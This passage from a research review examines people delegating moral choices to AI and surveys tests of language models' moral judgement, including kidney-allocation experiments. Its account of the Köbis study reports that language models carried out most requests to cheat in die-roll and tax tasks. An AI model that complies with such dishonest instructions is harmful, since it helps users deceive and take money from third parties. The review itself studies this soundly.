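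The design would not rule out the explanation that people might think harder about the AI at the higher probability. Showing them some of its past choices would give careful thinkers evidence to consider, but it would also remove much of the uncertainty that wiggle room depends on.

A study needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. In Hüholt and Szech's study, real consequences raised capability ratings by d = 0.17 among people offered an AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study needs about 540 people per group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.17²). Hüholt and Szech had roughly 1,200 people per group, so the true d could plausibly be as low as 0.09. A study would need more than 1,900 people per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect that small.

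Testing an interaction takes more people because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.17 takes about 1,090 people in each of four groups, or roughly 4,350 in all. The improved experiment has eight groups (two delegates, two probabilities and two timings), so about 540 people in each would be enough to test the interaction with both timings combined. That would also be enough to test the effect of stakes on beliefs about the AI separately for each timing. Directly testing whether that effect differs between the timings would take about twice as many people in the groups offered the AI.

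Delegation itself is harder to study because detecting a rise in delegation to AI of 3.8 points, the same as before, would take roughly 2,200 people at each probability, twice as many as this design provides. The wider gap between 5 and 95 percent might produce a larger rise, but nobody has tested this. With donations of $5 or $7, as in the original experiment, the researchers would pay the charities about $11,000 to $15,000.

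## Shifting responsibility to AI when money is at stake

Hüholt and Szech claim that people who face a real moral choice want to be rid of responsibility for it, and that an AI relieves them of that responsibility better than another person would. Other experiments with real payoffs bear on both claims, but in most of them, unlike in the donation experiment, participants could make money by treating someone unfairly.

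### Blaming a human delegate

Bartling and Fischbacher showed in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) that people who delegate an unfair decision to another person can escape some of the blame for it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) summarise the work in *Hiding Behind Machines* as showing that blame can sometimes pass to the delegate, and that the prospect of this is a powerful motive for delegating.

Delegators can shift blame even to someone who is incompetent or not free to choose. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill in which delegators shifted blame to someone who was effectively powerless. In another, by Oexl and Grossman, they shifted it even though delegating had ruled out a moral outcome. If people assigned blame by who controlled the result, these delegators would have kept all of it.

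Delegators don't always look for competence. Steffel and colleagues' participants cared more about passing on responsibility than about the delegate's expertise. The chance to profit may also affect whom delegators choose. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to divide money for them. They tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell.

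These findings support the claim that people delegate to escape responsibility. They fit less well with Hüholt and Szech's suggestion that delegating to another person is hard to excuse, since people in these experiments avoided responsibility quite successfully by delegating to other people. But they stood to gain from an unfair choice, and someone who wants to keep most of the money benefits from having another person make that choice. Choosing between mosquito nets and vitamins involves no unfair choice to disown, so people may gain little from delegating it to a stranger.

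### Blaming someone whose machine failed

In the donation experiment, more people delegated to an AI than to a human. Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found the opposite in *Rage against the machine*, where participants were reluctant to delegate a task that affected someone else's earnings to a machine. Impartial observers also rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human.

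Feier and colleagues studied how a delegator's reputation changes once the result is known. In 2019, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was also a participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. A computer picked one of the ten answers, and the recipient got the bonus only if that answer was correct.

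Participants also judged the person who had made this decision for them, by raising or lowering that person's pay by up to 40 points, worth 10 cents each. They set four amounts in advance, one each for success and failure with and without delegation. The researchers then applied the one that matched what had happened.

| Delegate available | Result | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating | Extra reward for delegating |
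|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Machine | Success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Human | Failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine | Failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Even failure earned a small reward on average, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Only the 4.43-point difference in the last row was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a human.

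After a failure, delegating earned 4.43 extra points with a machine and 0.97 with a human, a difference of 3.46 points, or about 35 cents. The paper does not report a direct test of this difference, but based on the published p-values, chance alone would produce one this large about one time in five. Delegating to a machine also earned 3.22 extra points after a success, nearly as many as after a failure, so participants may simply have liked the decision to use the machine, whatever the outcome.

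Feier and colleagues' findings about failures are compatible with Gogoll and Uhl's. Gogoll and Uhl's observers judged the decision to delegate, and someone who gives a machine a task that matters to another person can look careless. Feier and colleagues' participants judged the decision together with its result. After a failure, people may ask whether the delegator could have prevented it, and a machine's mistake can seem harder for the delegator to control than one the delegator makes personally. A hospital manager might therefore be criticized for adopting scheduling software, yet be blamed less for the software's mistake than for making the same mistake herself.

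This requires people to judge delegation differently when they think about its results. Someone who judged consistently would rate delegation in general somewhere between successful and failed delegation. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, people who delegated to a machine received more on average than people who delegated to a human, whether the delegation succeeded or failed. Someone who consistently favoured machines in both cases would not have disapproved of delegating to them in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment.

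Other differences between the experiments may therefore matter too. Gogoll and Uhl used a mathematical task, while Feier and colleagues chose visual puzzles so that participants would find algorithmic mistakes plausible. Feier and colleagues also showed participants how often the delegate erred, and programmed the algorithm to do exactly as well as the people in the room. Delegating to a machine is harder to call careless when the machine is known to be as good as a person.

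There is also some evidence that people don't mind when others delegate to an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games in which a language model sometimes made their partner's decision. They treated partners who chose to delegate about as generously as partners whose decisions were randomly assigned to the model.

None of this directly explains why people delegated in the donation experiment, because nobody there could reward or punish them for it, and the only blame they could escape was self-blame.

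### Feeling responsible alongside a machine

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine instead of another person. Participants played a version of the dictator game in which they decided jointly with either a human or a machine partner. They felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine as with a human. Their choices did not differ significantly either, though Feier and colleagues report that they were slightly less selfish with a machine.

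Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report a similar result in *Algorithms as partners in crime*. Participants made similar decisions whether the other decision-maker, who could correct their actions, was a machine or a human.

A null result for shared decisions doesn't rule out an effect when people hand over a decision completely. But the donation experiment gives little reason to expect a large one, since people who delegated to the AI felt only slightly less responsible than those who delegated to a human. An AI may well relieve people of responsibility, but only about as much as a person would.

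People behave more selfishly when they share responsibility for what an AI does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had participants make 30 choices about dividing money with another person. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which determined half of both people's total payoff. Some participants trained the algorithm alone, some trained it with one other person, and some were among 100 people who trained it. Those who shared the training made more selfish choices than those who trained it alone.

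Someone whose data make up a hundredth of the total might also take more money now to make up for having less influence on what the algorithm will pay them later. To separate this explanation from reduced responsibility, Klockmann and colleagues added a group whose choices alone trained an algorithm that divided money between two other people. These participants had full responsibility but nothing to gain from the algorithm's choice. They behaved much like those who trained an algorithm for themselves, which suggests that responsibility made the difference.

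In this experiment, however, responsibility passed to other people, because their choices diluted each participant's influence. The algorithm only combined those choices. The experiment had no version in which a human combined them, so it can't show that involving a machine makes it easier for people to behave selfishly.

### Paying in time to involve ChatGPT

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked participants to divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they spent much longer on the experiment. About 35 percent chose to involve ChatGPT, and they gave the recipient significantly less than those who did not.

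ChatGPT's job was to carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. There was a quicker way to make the transfer, so people who involved ChatGPT must have had another reason. Tontrup and Sprigman think they wanted to feel less responsible for keeping the money. People who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, but they may have assigned it responsibility afterwards to justify having used it.

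Tontrup and Sprigman found that people with a generally prosocial outlook were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This counts against the explanation that the people who involved it were more selfish and would have given less anyway. Tontrup and Sprigman interpret the finding as a sign that prosocial people have more guilt to avoid when they keep money. This is plausible, but a prosocial person who had already decided to keep more than usual might also have turned to ChatGPT for an excuse.

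The control condition with a plain computer program could help show whether people used ChatGPT because they could treat it as a responsible agent. If so, fewer people should use a program that nobody would hold responsible, and those offered the program should give more on average. The published summary does not include the control result. Even a clear difference might have another explanation, because some people may have accepted the delay out of curiosity about ChatGPT, which they would not feel about a plain program.

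### Cheating without giving the order

How people instruct a machine can matter more than the fact that it is a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this and reports 13 experiments. In the first two main studies, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point reported. The true total was 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

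Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple algorithm and told it what to do in one of three ways. The results were very similar whether delegation was compulsory (Study 1, with 597 people) or optional (Study 2, with 801).

| How the rolls were reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Every report matches the roll | about 95% |
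| By a machine following written rules | All six rules match the roll | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on an example dataset | The honest dataset out of three | about 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on a dial | The "maximize accuracy" end of a seven-step dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this pattern to plausible deniability. To cheat with written rules, a person has to state that a roll of 1 should be reported as a 6. With the dial, they can ask for more profit and leave the method to the machine. This resembles moral wiggle room, because the vague instruction lets people profit from a lie they never spelled out.

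Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Someone who set the dial at random would choose the honest setting one time in seven (14 percent), almost exactly the share of participants who chose it. Some participants might also have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise between two goals the experimenters offered. Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the dial to refer only to profit. The dial therefore does seem to encourage cheating, but the drop from 95 to 15 percent doesn't show that 80 percent of people decided to lie.

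The researchers had not expected the drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote explicit rules. These participants could not hide their intent in vague instructions, yet more of them cheated than when people reported the rolls themselves. Delegating may in itself make cheating easier. It may also be easier to write a dishonest rule once than to look at a roll and misreport it several times.

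Participants took advantage of deniability when they had it, but they didn't seem to delegate in order to get it. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use the vaguer methods, the dial or the training data. In Study 2, though, about half delegated whichever method they were offered.

The first two studies had no human delegates. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine. In Study 4, 695 people earned money and had to declare it in a tax task, where 35 percent of the declared income went to the Red Cross. They intended the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human 85.0 percent. The difference was statistically significant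 but small, and human raters who read the instructions did not detect it.

Human and machine delegates differed much more in how often they followed the instructions. Humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 percent of such requests in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. A human delegate's conscience may therefore be a safeguard against cheating, even when the person giving the instructions feels no more responsible than they would with a machine.

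Participants also answered questions about guilt and responsibility, but Köbis and colleagues found no clear way to interpret the answers. The experiments show what people do when a method lets them stay vague, but not that they do it because they feel less responsible.

Participants in the donation experiment handed over the choice without saying what they wanted, which is the vaguest possible instruction. They did this with both kinds of delegate, so vagueness alone can't explain why more people chose to delegate to the AI.

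### Gaining money or gaining relief

Someone who wants to keep money and someone who wants to avoid a hard choice need different things from an AI. Suppose a woman could keep an extra $5 by treating a stranger unfairly, but the guilt would feel as bad as losing $6, so she shares the money. If involving an AI halved the guilt, keeping the money would leave her $2 better off ($5 − $3), and she might do it. She doesn't have to believe that the AI is good at moral decisions. A morally capable AI might even be less useful to her, because it could refuse to help.

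When people choose between two charities, they have no money to keep for themselves. If they care about the charities, a higher opinion of the AI's moral capability makes it easier for them to seek relief by delegating the choice. Belief adaptation, as Hüholt and Szech describe it, is therefore mainly a theory about people in this position, whereas most of the experiments with payoffs study people who can keep money for themselves.

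They also collected little evidence on capability beliefs.

| Study | What participants could gain | Evidence on capability beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gogoll and Uhl | Rewards from observers | Measured how useful people thought the machine was and how much they trusted it |
| Feier and colleagues | Rewards from the person affected | Showed everyone the delegate's record instead of asking what they believed |
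| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Money at someone else's expense | None in the main results, which cover responsibility, guilt and choices |
| Klockmann and colleagues | Money at someone else's expense | Asked how other people would choose, not how well the AI would |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | Money at someone else's expense | None reported, but they measured the AI's perceived responsibility |
| Köbis and colleagues | Money from false reports | Asked which delegate would better follow the participant's intentions |

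Only two of the studies, by Gogoll and Uhl and by Feier and colleagues, looked at people who made no money directly from delegating. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor trust in it could explain people's reluctance to use it, so they relied on humans and machines differently for some other reason. This is compatible with belief adaptation, which allows people to have other reasons as well, but we shouldn't assume that a change in delegation reflects a change in opinion about the AI.

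If people prefer an AI to a human only because they can imagine that it is more capable, the preference should disappear when they know that it isn't. Feier and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this, because participants saw the delegate's record, which left them little room to adjust their beliefs. 56.2 percent delegated to the machine and 46.1 percent to a human. The difference was not significant, and Feier and colleagues conclude that people did not exploit the machine to avoid punishment.

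However, the 10-point gap is about as large as the one in Hüholt and Szech's first study, which had more than five times as many participants. The smaller study had only 149 people, so its 95 percent interval is wide, running from about 6 points in favour of the human to 26 in favour of the machine. The data are compatible both with no preference and with a stronger preference for machines than Hüholt and Szech found.

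The evidence is clearer that Feier and colleagues' participants cared about the quality of the decision. They were paid extra for correctly estimating how many puzzles they had got wrong, and each additional error they expected raised the odds of delegating by about 50 percent. They seem to have delegated mostly to help the person who would receive the bonus. But puzzles have right answers, so people who do badly at them have a good reason to let another decide. That reason is missing when the choice is between two good charities, so wanting relief from the decision may matter more there.

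Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who had never used such a system may have been warier of machines than Hüholt and Szech's participants. That might help explain why Gogoll and Uhl found reluctance while Hüholt and Szech found a preference, but the tasks differed too much to tell how much of the difference is due to timing.

### Who asks an AI for its reasons

In the two experiments on explanations by Hüholt and three co-authors, most participants wanted to know why an AI had decided as it did. The researchers also examined who was more likely to ask. No money was at stake and nothing was delegated, so the experiments concern curiosity and discomfort more than responsibility.

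Participants first said what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, and then saw what an AI had decided. In the moral version, the car would hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The researchers had trained the AI on data from the Moral Machine experiment, a very large survey about whom self-driving cars should spare, so its decisions reflected the public's answers. In the neutral version, the car would only damage property. Participants could read an explanation or decline it, but everyone waited 90 seconds, so declining saved no time.

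Most people asked for it even when the AI had disagreed with them.

| Share who asked for the explanation | Moral case, AI disagreed | Moral case, AI agreed | Neutral case, AI disagreed | Neutral case, AI agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (393 people) | 77% | 88% | 91% | 84% |
| Second experiment (492 people) | 87% | 85% | 91% | 79% |

In the first experiment, people were less likely to ask for the AI's reason when it had contradicted their moral judgement, as one would expect if they wanted to protect that judgement. But the AI had contradicted only 50 people. For the second experiment, the researchers chose scenarios so that the AI agreed with about half of the participants in each version. This time, people asked slightly more often when the AI had disagreed with them on a moral question, and considerably more often when it had disagreed on a neutral one. The simplest interpretation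 is that people want to know the reason for a decision they did not expect.

Curiosity predicted who asked for the explanation in both experiments. Participants in the moral case of the first experiment expected to feel more anxious about reading it, but this did not make them avoid it. The second experiment measured a more specific discomfort, the unease of having one's views challenged. People who expected more of this unease were less likely to ask for the explanation when the AI had disagreed with them, but the unease made no clear difference when the AI had agreed.

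The researchers also measured two motives on seven-point scales in the second experiment. Each extra point of wanting an accurate understanding roughly tripled the odds of asking for an explanation. Each extra point of wanting to defend one's own judgement cut the odds by about 55 percent when the AI had disagreed and by about 27 percent when it had agreed. The difference between those two reductions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069), so it only weakly suggests that people avoid explanations to avoid being contradicted.

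These links are correlations, and the questions make them hard to interpret. On one item, participants reported whether they had wanted "the most accurate possible understanding of the situation", and anyone who had just asked for an explanation would find it natural to agree. On another, meant to measure defensiveness, they reported how much they had thought about their own original decision when evaluating the AI's, but a person can do that with an open mind.

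Hüholt's analyses take account of people's general attitudes towards AI and how useful they expected the explanation to be, but not of how well they thought the AI made moral decisions. They therefore can't show whether people who rate an AI highly are more likely to prefer not to see its explanation. A request for an explanation also doesn't prove that someone wants to check the AI's decision, because, as Hüholt points out, people whose judgement matches the AI's may read its reasons for reassurance.

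A stronger test would offer an explanation to people who have just delegated a donation to an AI, and measure whether they refuse the explanation more often when the donation is real than when it is imaginary.

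## What tests of AI moral judgement show

Nobody scored the AI's choices in the donation experiment, but other researchers have scored AI systems on moral tasks. They usually test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results depend heavily on the scoring standard and the model, and many of the best-known scores are for models that developers have since replaced.

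### Agreement with people

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared three models with nearly 700 people who had labelled the moral content of more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Their labels, about 250,000 in all, use the categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post urging people to respect their elders appeals to authority.

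Annotators often disagree about such labels, so there is no agreed set of correct answers. Skorski and Landowska estimated the answers with a Bayesian model, which infers the most probable label for each text and the reliability of each annotator at the same time. The model gives more weight to annotators whose labels tend to match its estimates. The researchers then treated each AI model as another annotator and calculated its error rates in the same way.

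| | Missed a moral value that was there | Marked one that wasn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, on average | 19.4% | 16.1% | about 82% |
| Human annotators, on average | 52.7% | 10.1% | about 69% |

The three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on texts that express a given value and texts that don't. They missed far fewer texts that expressed the value than annotators typically did, but raised more false alarms. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, ranked only around the middle on authority, loyalty and sanctity in news passages.

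The size of the models' lead depends on how the researchers define the right answer. In earlier work, Skorski and Landowska counted a value as present if at least one annotator had marked it, and by that rule the models missed more values than expected. The task also differs from moral judgement, because someone can recognise that a text appeals to fairness without knowing what would be fair.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested whether models can reproduce people's moral verdicts. They recruited 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Across 144 scenarios, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Even GPT-3.5, a much older model, reached 0.93.

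These correlations make the match look closer than it is, because a model that exaggerated every human rating by half would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-5's ratings were typically off by about one point on the scale (a mean squared error of 1.00), and Qwen-3-32B's by about three-quarters of a point. When Dillion and colleagues split the human sample in half at random, the two halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points. GPT-5 is therefore very good at predicting which acts Americans consider worse, but less good at predicting how much worse.

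An average also hides disagreement. Researchers have often tried to recover the spread of opinion by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, but the answers vary much less than people's do. Dillion and colleagues got closer by asking for the spread directly, for example by having GPT-5 estimate what share of people would pick each rating. Someone who asks a chatbot for its view may therefore get a single answer to a question that divides the public, even though the model could have estimated the split.

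The match is weaker outside the United States. On 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the national averages, and Llama 3.3 70B's had 0.50. GPT-4.1's estimates were among its most accurate for the United States and Italy, and among its least accurate for Greece and Japan. When Llama 3.3 predicted individual respondents' answers from their sex, age, religion and other details, the correlation fell to 0.28. Dillion and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on these questions, so newer models might do better.

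A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how closely its moral judgements match people's. Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree with each other, but poorly how far the models' own answers would be from people's.

People's expectations of AI may also be out of date. Myers and Everett's participants expected an AI adviser to be strictly utilitarian. But when Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), both models gave utilitarian answers to some and rule-based answers to others.

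### Noticing what matters

Agreement tests usually give the model a case with most of the irrelevant details already removed. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. It concluded that almost all of them do much of the work of picking out what is morally relevant before the model sees the case, which it calls "moral packaging". A vignette about the hospital manager would mention the two wards, the nurse and the patients at risk, and little else. The manager's inbox would also contain a broken lift, a parking complaint and a rota with an error in it, with nothing to mark the line that matters. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers gave models raw information of this kind.

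The survey found other gaps:

- 66 papers used fixed sets of cases, which models may have met in training.
- 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 asked whether a verdict was reasonable.
- 33 asked the model to justify its verdict.
- 3 tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

Snoswell and colleagues call noticing what matters "moral sensitivity". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested it in two experiments with six models that are now old. In the first, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 vignettes from published research. In the second, they answered the same questions about 12 new cases. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from these cases and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. In each experiment, nearly 600 judges compared pairs of answers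 and picked the better one.

The published estimates are easiest to read when converted into the percentage chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the lay person's for how well it identified what mattered.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
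| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was. But irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop. The second experiment also used different cases, judges and lay writers, so better human answers could account for part of it. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers for each vignette, so a model that tied with those answers may have done better than an average person.

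The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, and the judges did not prefer these to lay people's answers. Either philosophers have no advantage on such cases or lay judges don't recognise it, so lay judges' preferences are a weak test of expertise.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short, unrelated stories before moral scenarios, such as a description of a foul smell before a choice about helping a hit-and-run victim. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, over 30 percent less likely, on average, to choose the right action in clear-cut cases. GPT-4.1's verdicts on other people's behaviour did not reliably change.

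Newer models seem to handle noise better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case, once in clean form and again with distracting stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added. The researchers then measured how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same.

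Average similarity ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Lists from two unrelated cases scored about 0.61. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but most of the content stayed the same.

This is good evidence that distraction doesn't seriously disrupt these models, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and when noise is added it keeps nine but loses the one that should decide it. If the nine score 0.88 each and the lost one 0.61, the average is still 0.85. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that produced the same generic list for every version of a case would also pass. They had no human participants, so the test can't show whether people would have been steadier.

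MoReBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tests how complete a model's moral analysis is. It pairs moral dilemmas with checklists, written by professional philosophers, of what a good analysis should contain. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that models score poorly on it because they write open-ended answers, while the philosophers write checklists. They therefore had models write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and used an automated judge to count how much of the philosophers' content appeared.

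| Model | Coverage when writing a checklist | Coverage in an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

The scores also depend on how the philosophers worded the criteria. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 percent of the criteria were more specific than MoReBench's rules allow, and rewriting those raised the scores of open-ended answers by 18.4 points on average.

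So the models appear to know most of what philosophers would raise. But scores in the checklist column barely differ between Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, and the best models of 2026, which suggests they measure general knowledge more than skill. A long list can also cover the philosophers' points without showing which matter most. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice normally gets an open-ended answer, and the open-ended answers tested missed about three in ten of the philosophers' points under the original criteria.

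Lazar co-authored the pessimistic survey, both studies by Kilov and colleagues, and this re-analysis. The change from pessimism to optimism therefore comes largely from one group of collaborators, who changed both the models and the tests. Better models probably explain part of the change, but nobody has run the original noisy vignettes on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 with the same kind of human judges.

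Models can also suggest options that a dilemma leaves out. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 89.2 out of 100 on criteria from three moral theories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83.1 and humans averaged 74.5. Practical wisdom was the lowest or second-lowest score for both models and humans.

Some details should change a verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of 22 models gave different answers depending on how the case framed consequences, how emotionally vivid it was and how close the relationships in it were. Most people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger, so a model that responds to closeness may be getting something right. Whether vividness should count is much less obvious, and anyone who scores a model on it has to take a position on that question.

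### From judgement to allocation

A model can identify everything relevant to a decision and still make a choice that doesn't follow from it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) looked for this in decisions about scarce medical treatment, testing 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model generates intermediate steps before its answer, making 19 configurations.

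In the main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The 19 configurations rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42 among human participants in an earlier study.

People and models no longer agreed when they had to decide who got the kidney. Among the human participants, 67.6 percent gave it to Patient A, and most of the others left it to chance. Models with extended reasoning gave it to Patient A in 9.4 percent of their responses, and models without it did so in 24.7 percent. Nearly all the model configurations usually left the choice to chance, except Llama 4 Scout, which almost always picked Patient A. GPT-5.4 mini picked Patient B about one time in five.

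Hosseini and colleagues argue that this is not a failure to act on a judgement, although it looks like one. The models also rated it unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Someone can consistently hold that a smoker is responsible for smoking and that a hospital should not punish him for it. Many doctors would treat an injured drunk driver on the same principle. A model would be inconsistent if its choice about the kidney contradicted its own fairness rating.

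Most of the models that rated Patient B highly responsible but chose at random produced reasoning text that mentioned this responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. Such text may not reflect what produced the answer, just as people's explanations of their choices may be excuses. The preference for choosing at random is more credible because it also appeared when the researchers asked only about the allocation and when they reworded the random option.

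These models' choices about who should get a kidney agree poorly with the public's, though most of the models choose consistently. Neither result shows whose choices are right. The human participants were mainly Western and educated, and there is no consensus that patients should lose priority because of how they lived.

The gap matters for calibration even if the models' principle is sound, because success on one step of a moral decision is weak evidence of success on the next. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees a model assess responsibility as she would may wrongly expect it to recommend what she would.

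A model's success on one case may also be a poor guide to how it handles a similar one. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, yet gave Patient A the treatment in 85 percent of trials about hip replacements. This may be justified, because smoking makes recovery harder in the hip scenario. But a user who had seen the model's kidney decisions would have predicted its hip decisions badly. In an earlier study of kidney allocation, the same three researchers and Dickerson found that models rarely chose to flip a coin. They attribute the difference between the studies to details of the scenarios.

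The models also held Patient B much less responsible if he could not have known the risks, whereas people's ratings hardly changed. Here the models' answers follow the textbook principle of informed choice more closely than people's do, so a model might score low on agreement with people even though its judgement is better.

Some consistency tests don't cover models in the form many people use. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether models rank values coherently. For example, a model that prefers honesty to loyalty and loyalty to obedience should also prefer honesty to obedience. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so the study couldn't include Claude and had to test GPT-5.2 and the four other models without extended reasoning.

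The kidney allocation decisions were hypothetical, so the models were in much the same position as people in a hypothetical-consequence condition. Snoswell and colleagues caution that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. An AI that allocates real treatment would need to be tested in that role.

### Where there is no accepted standard

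Some researchers doubt that good answers show moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The paper also objects to using human answers as the benchmark, since reasonable people hold different values. It proposes testing whether a model's judgements have a coherent structure before anyone decides which values the model should have.

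*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the phrase "moral competence" is contested. If moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it, however good their answers are.

How much this matters depends on what a person wants from the AI. A good imitation gives good answers in familiar cases, which may be all that someone checking a list of considerations needs. Relying on it is riskier in unfamiliar cases, where there is no guarantee that its answers will still be good.

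### How much trust each ability deserves

The evidence supports more trust in AI moral judgement for some tasks than for others. Newer models may do better than the older ones in the table, but these scores can't show whether they do.

| Task | Models behind the evidence | Compared with people | Trust the evidence would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding moral content in text | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick | Usually better than the average annotator, with more false alarms | High for a first pass that a person then checks |
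| Predicting the average American verdict | GPT-5, Qwen-3-32B | Close, but less exact than another sample of people | High on which act people consider worse, moderate on how much worse |
| Predicting verdicts in other countries or by individuals | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B | Moderate match for countries, weak for individuals | Low without local evidence |
| Listing moral considerations | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Most of what philosophers list, but less in ordinary answers | High as a source of ideas, low as proof that nothing is missing |
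| Ignoring irrelevant detail | Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | No human comparison for these models | Moderate, and lower for small or old models |
| Allocating scarce treatment | 19 configurations of 12 models | Most differ sharply from the majority | Low as a guide to what the public would choose |
| Giving the right verdict in a contested dilemma | None | No accepted standard | No particular level |

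Hüholt and Szech's participants could delegate a donation, which falls in the last row. A participant who pictured a chatbot could reasonably have expected useful advice from it about nets and vitamins, but could not have learned from the tests whether to let it choose.

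## Whether people tell good moral advice from bad

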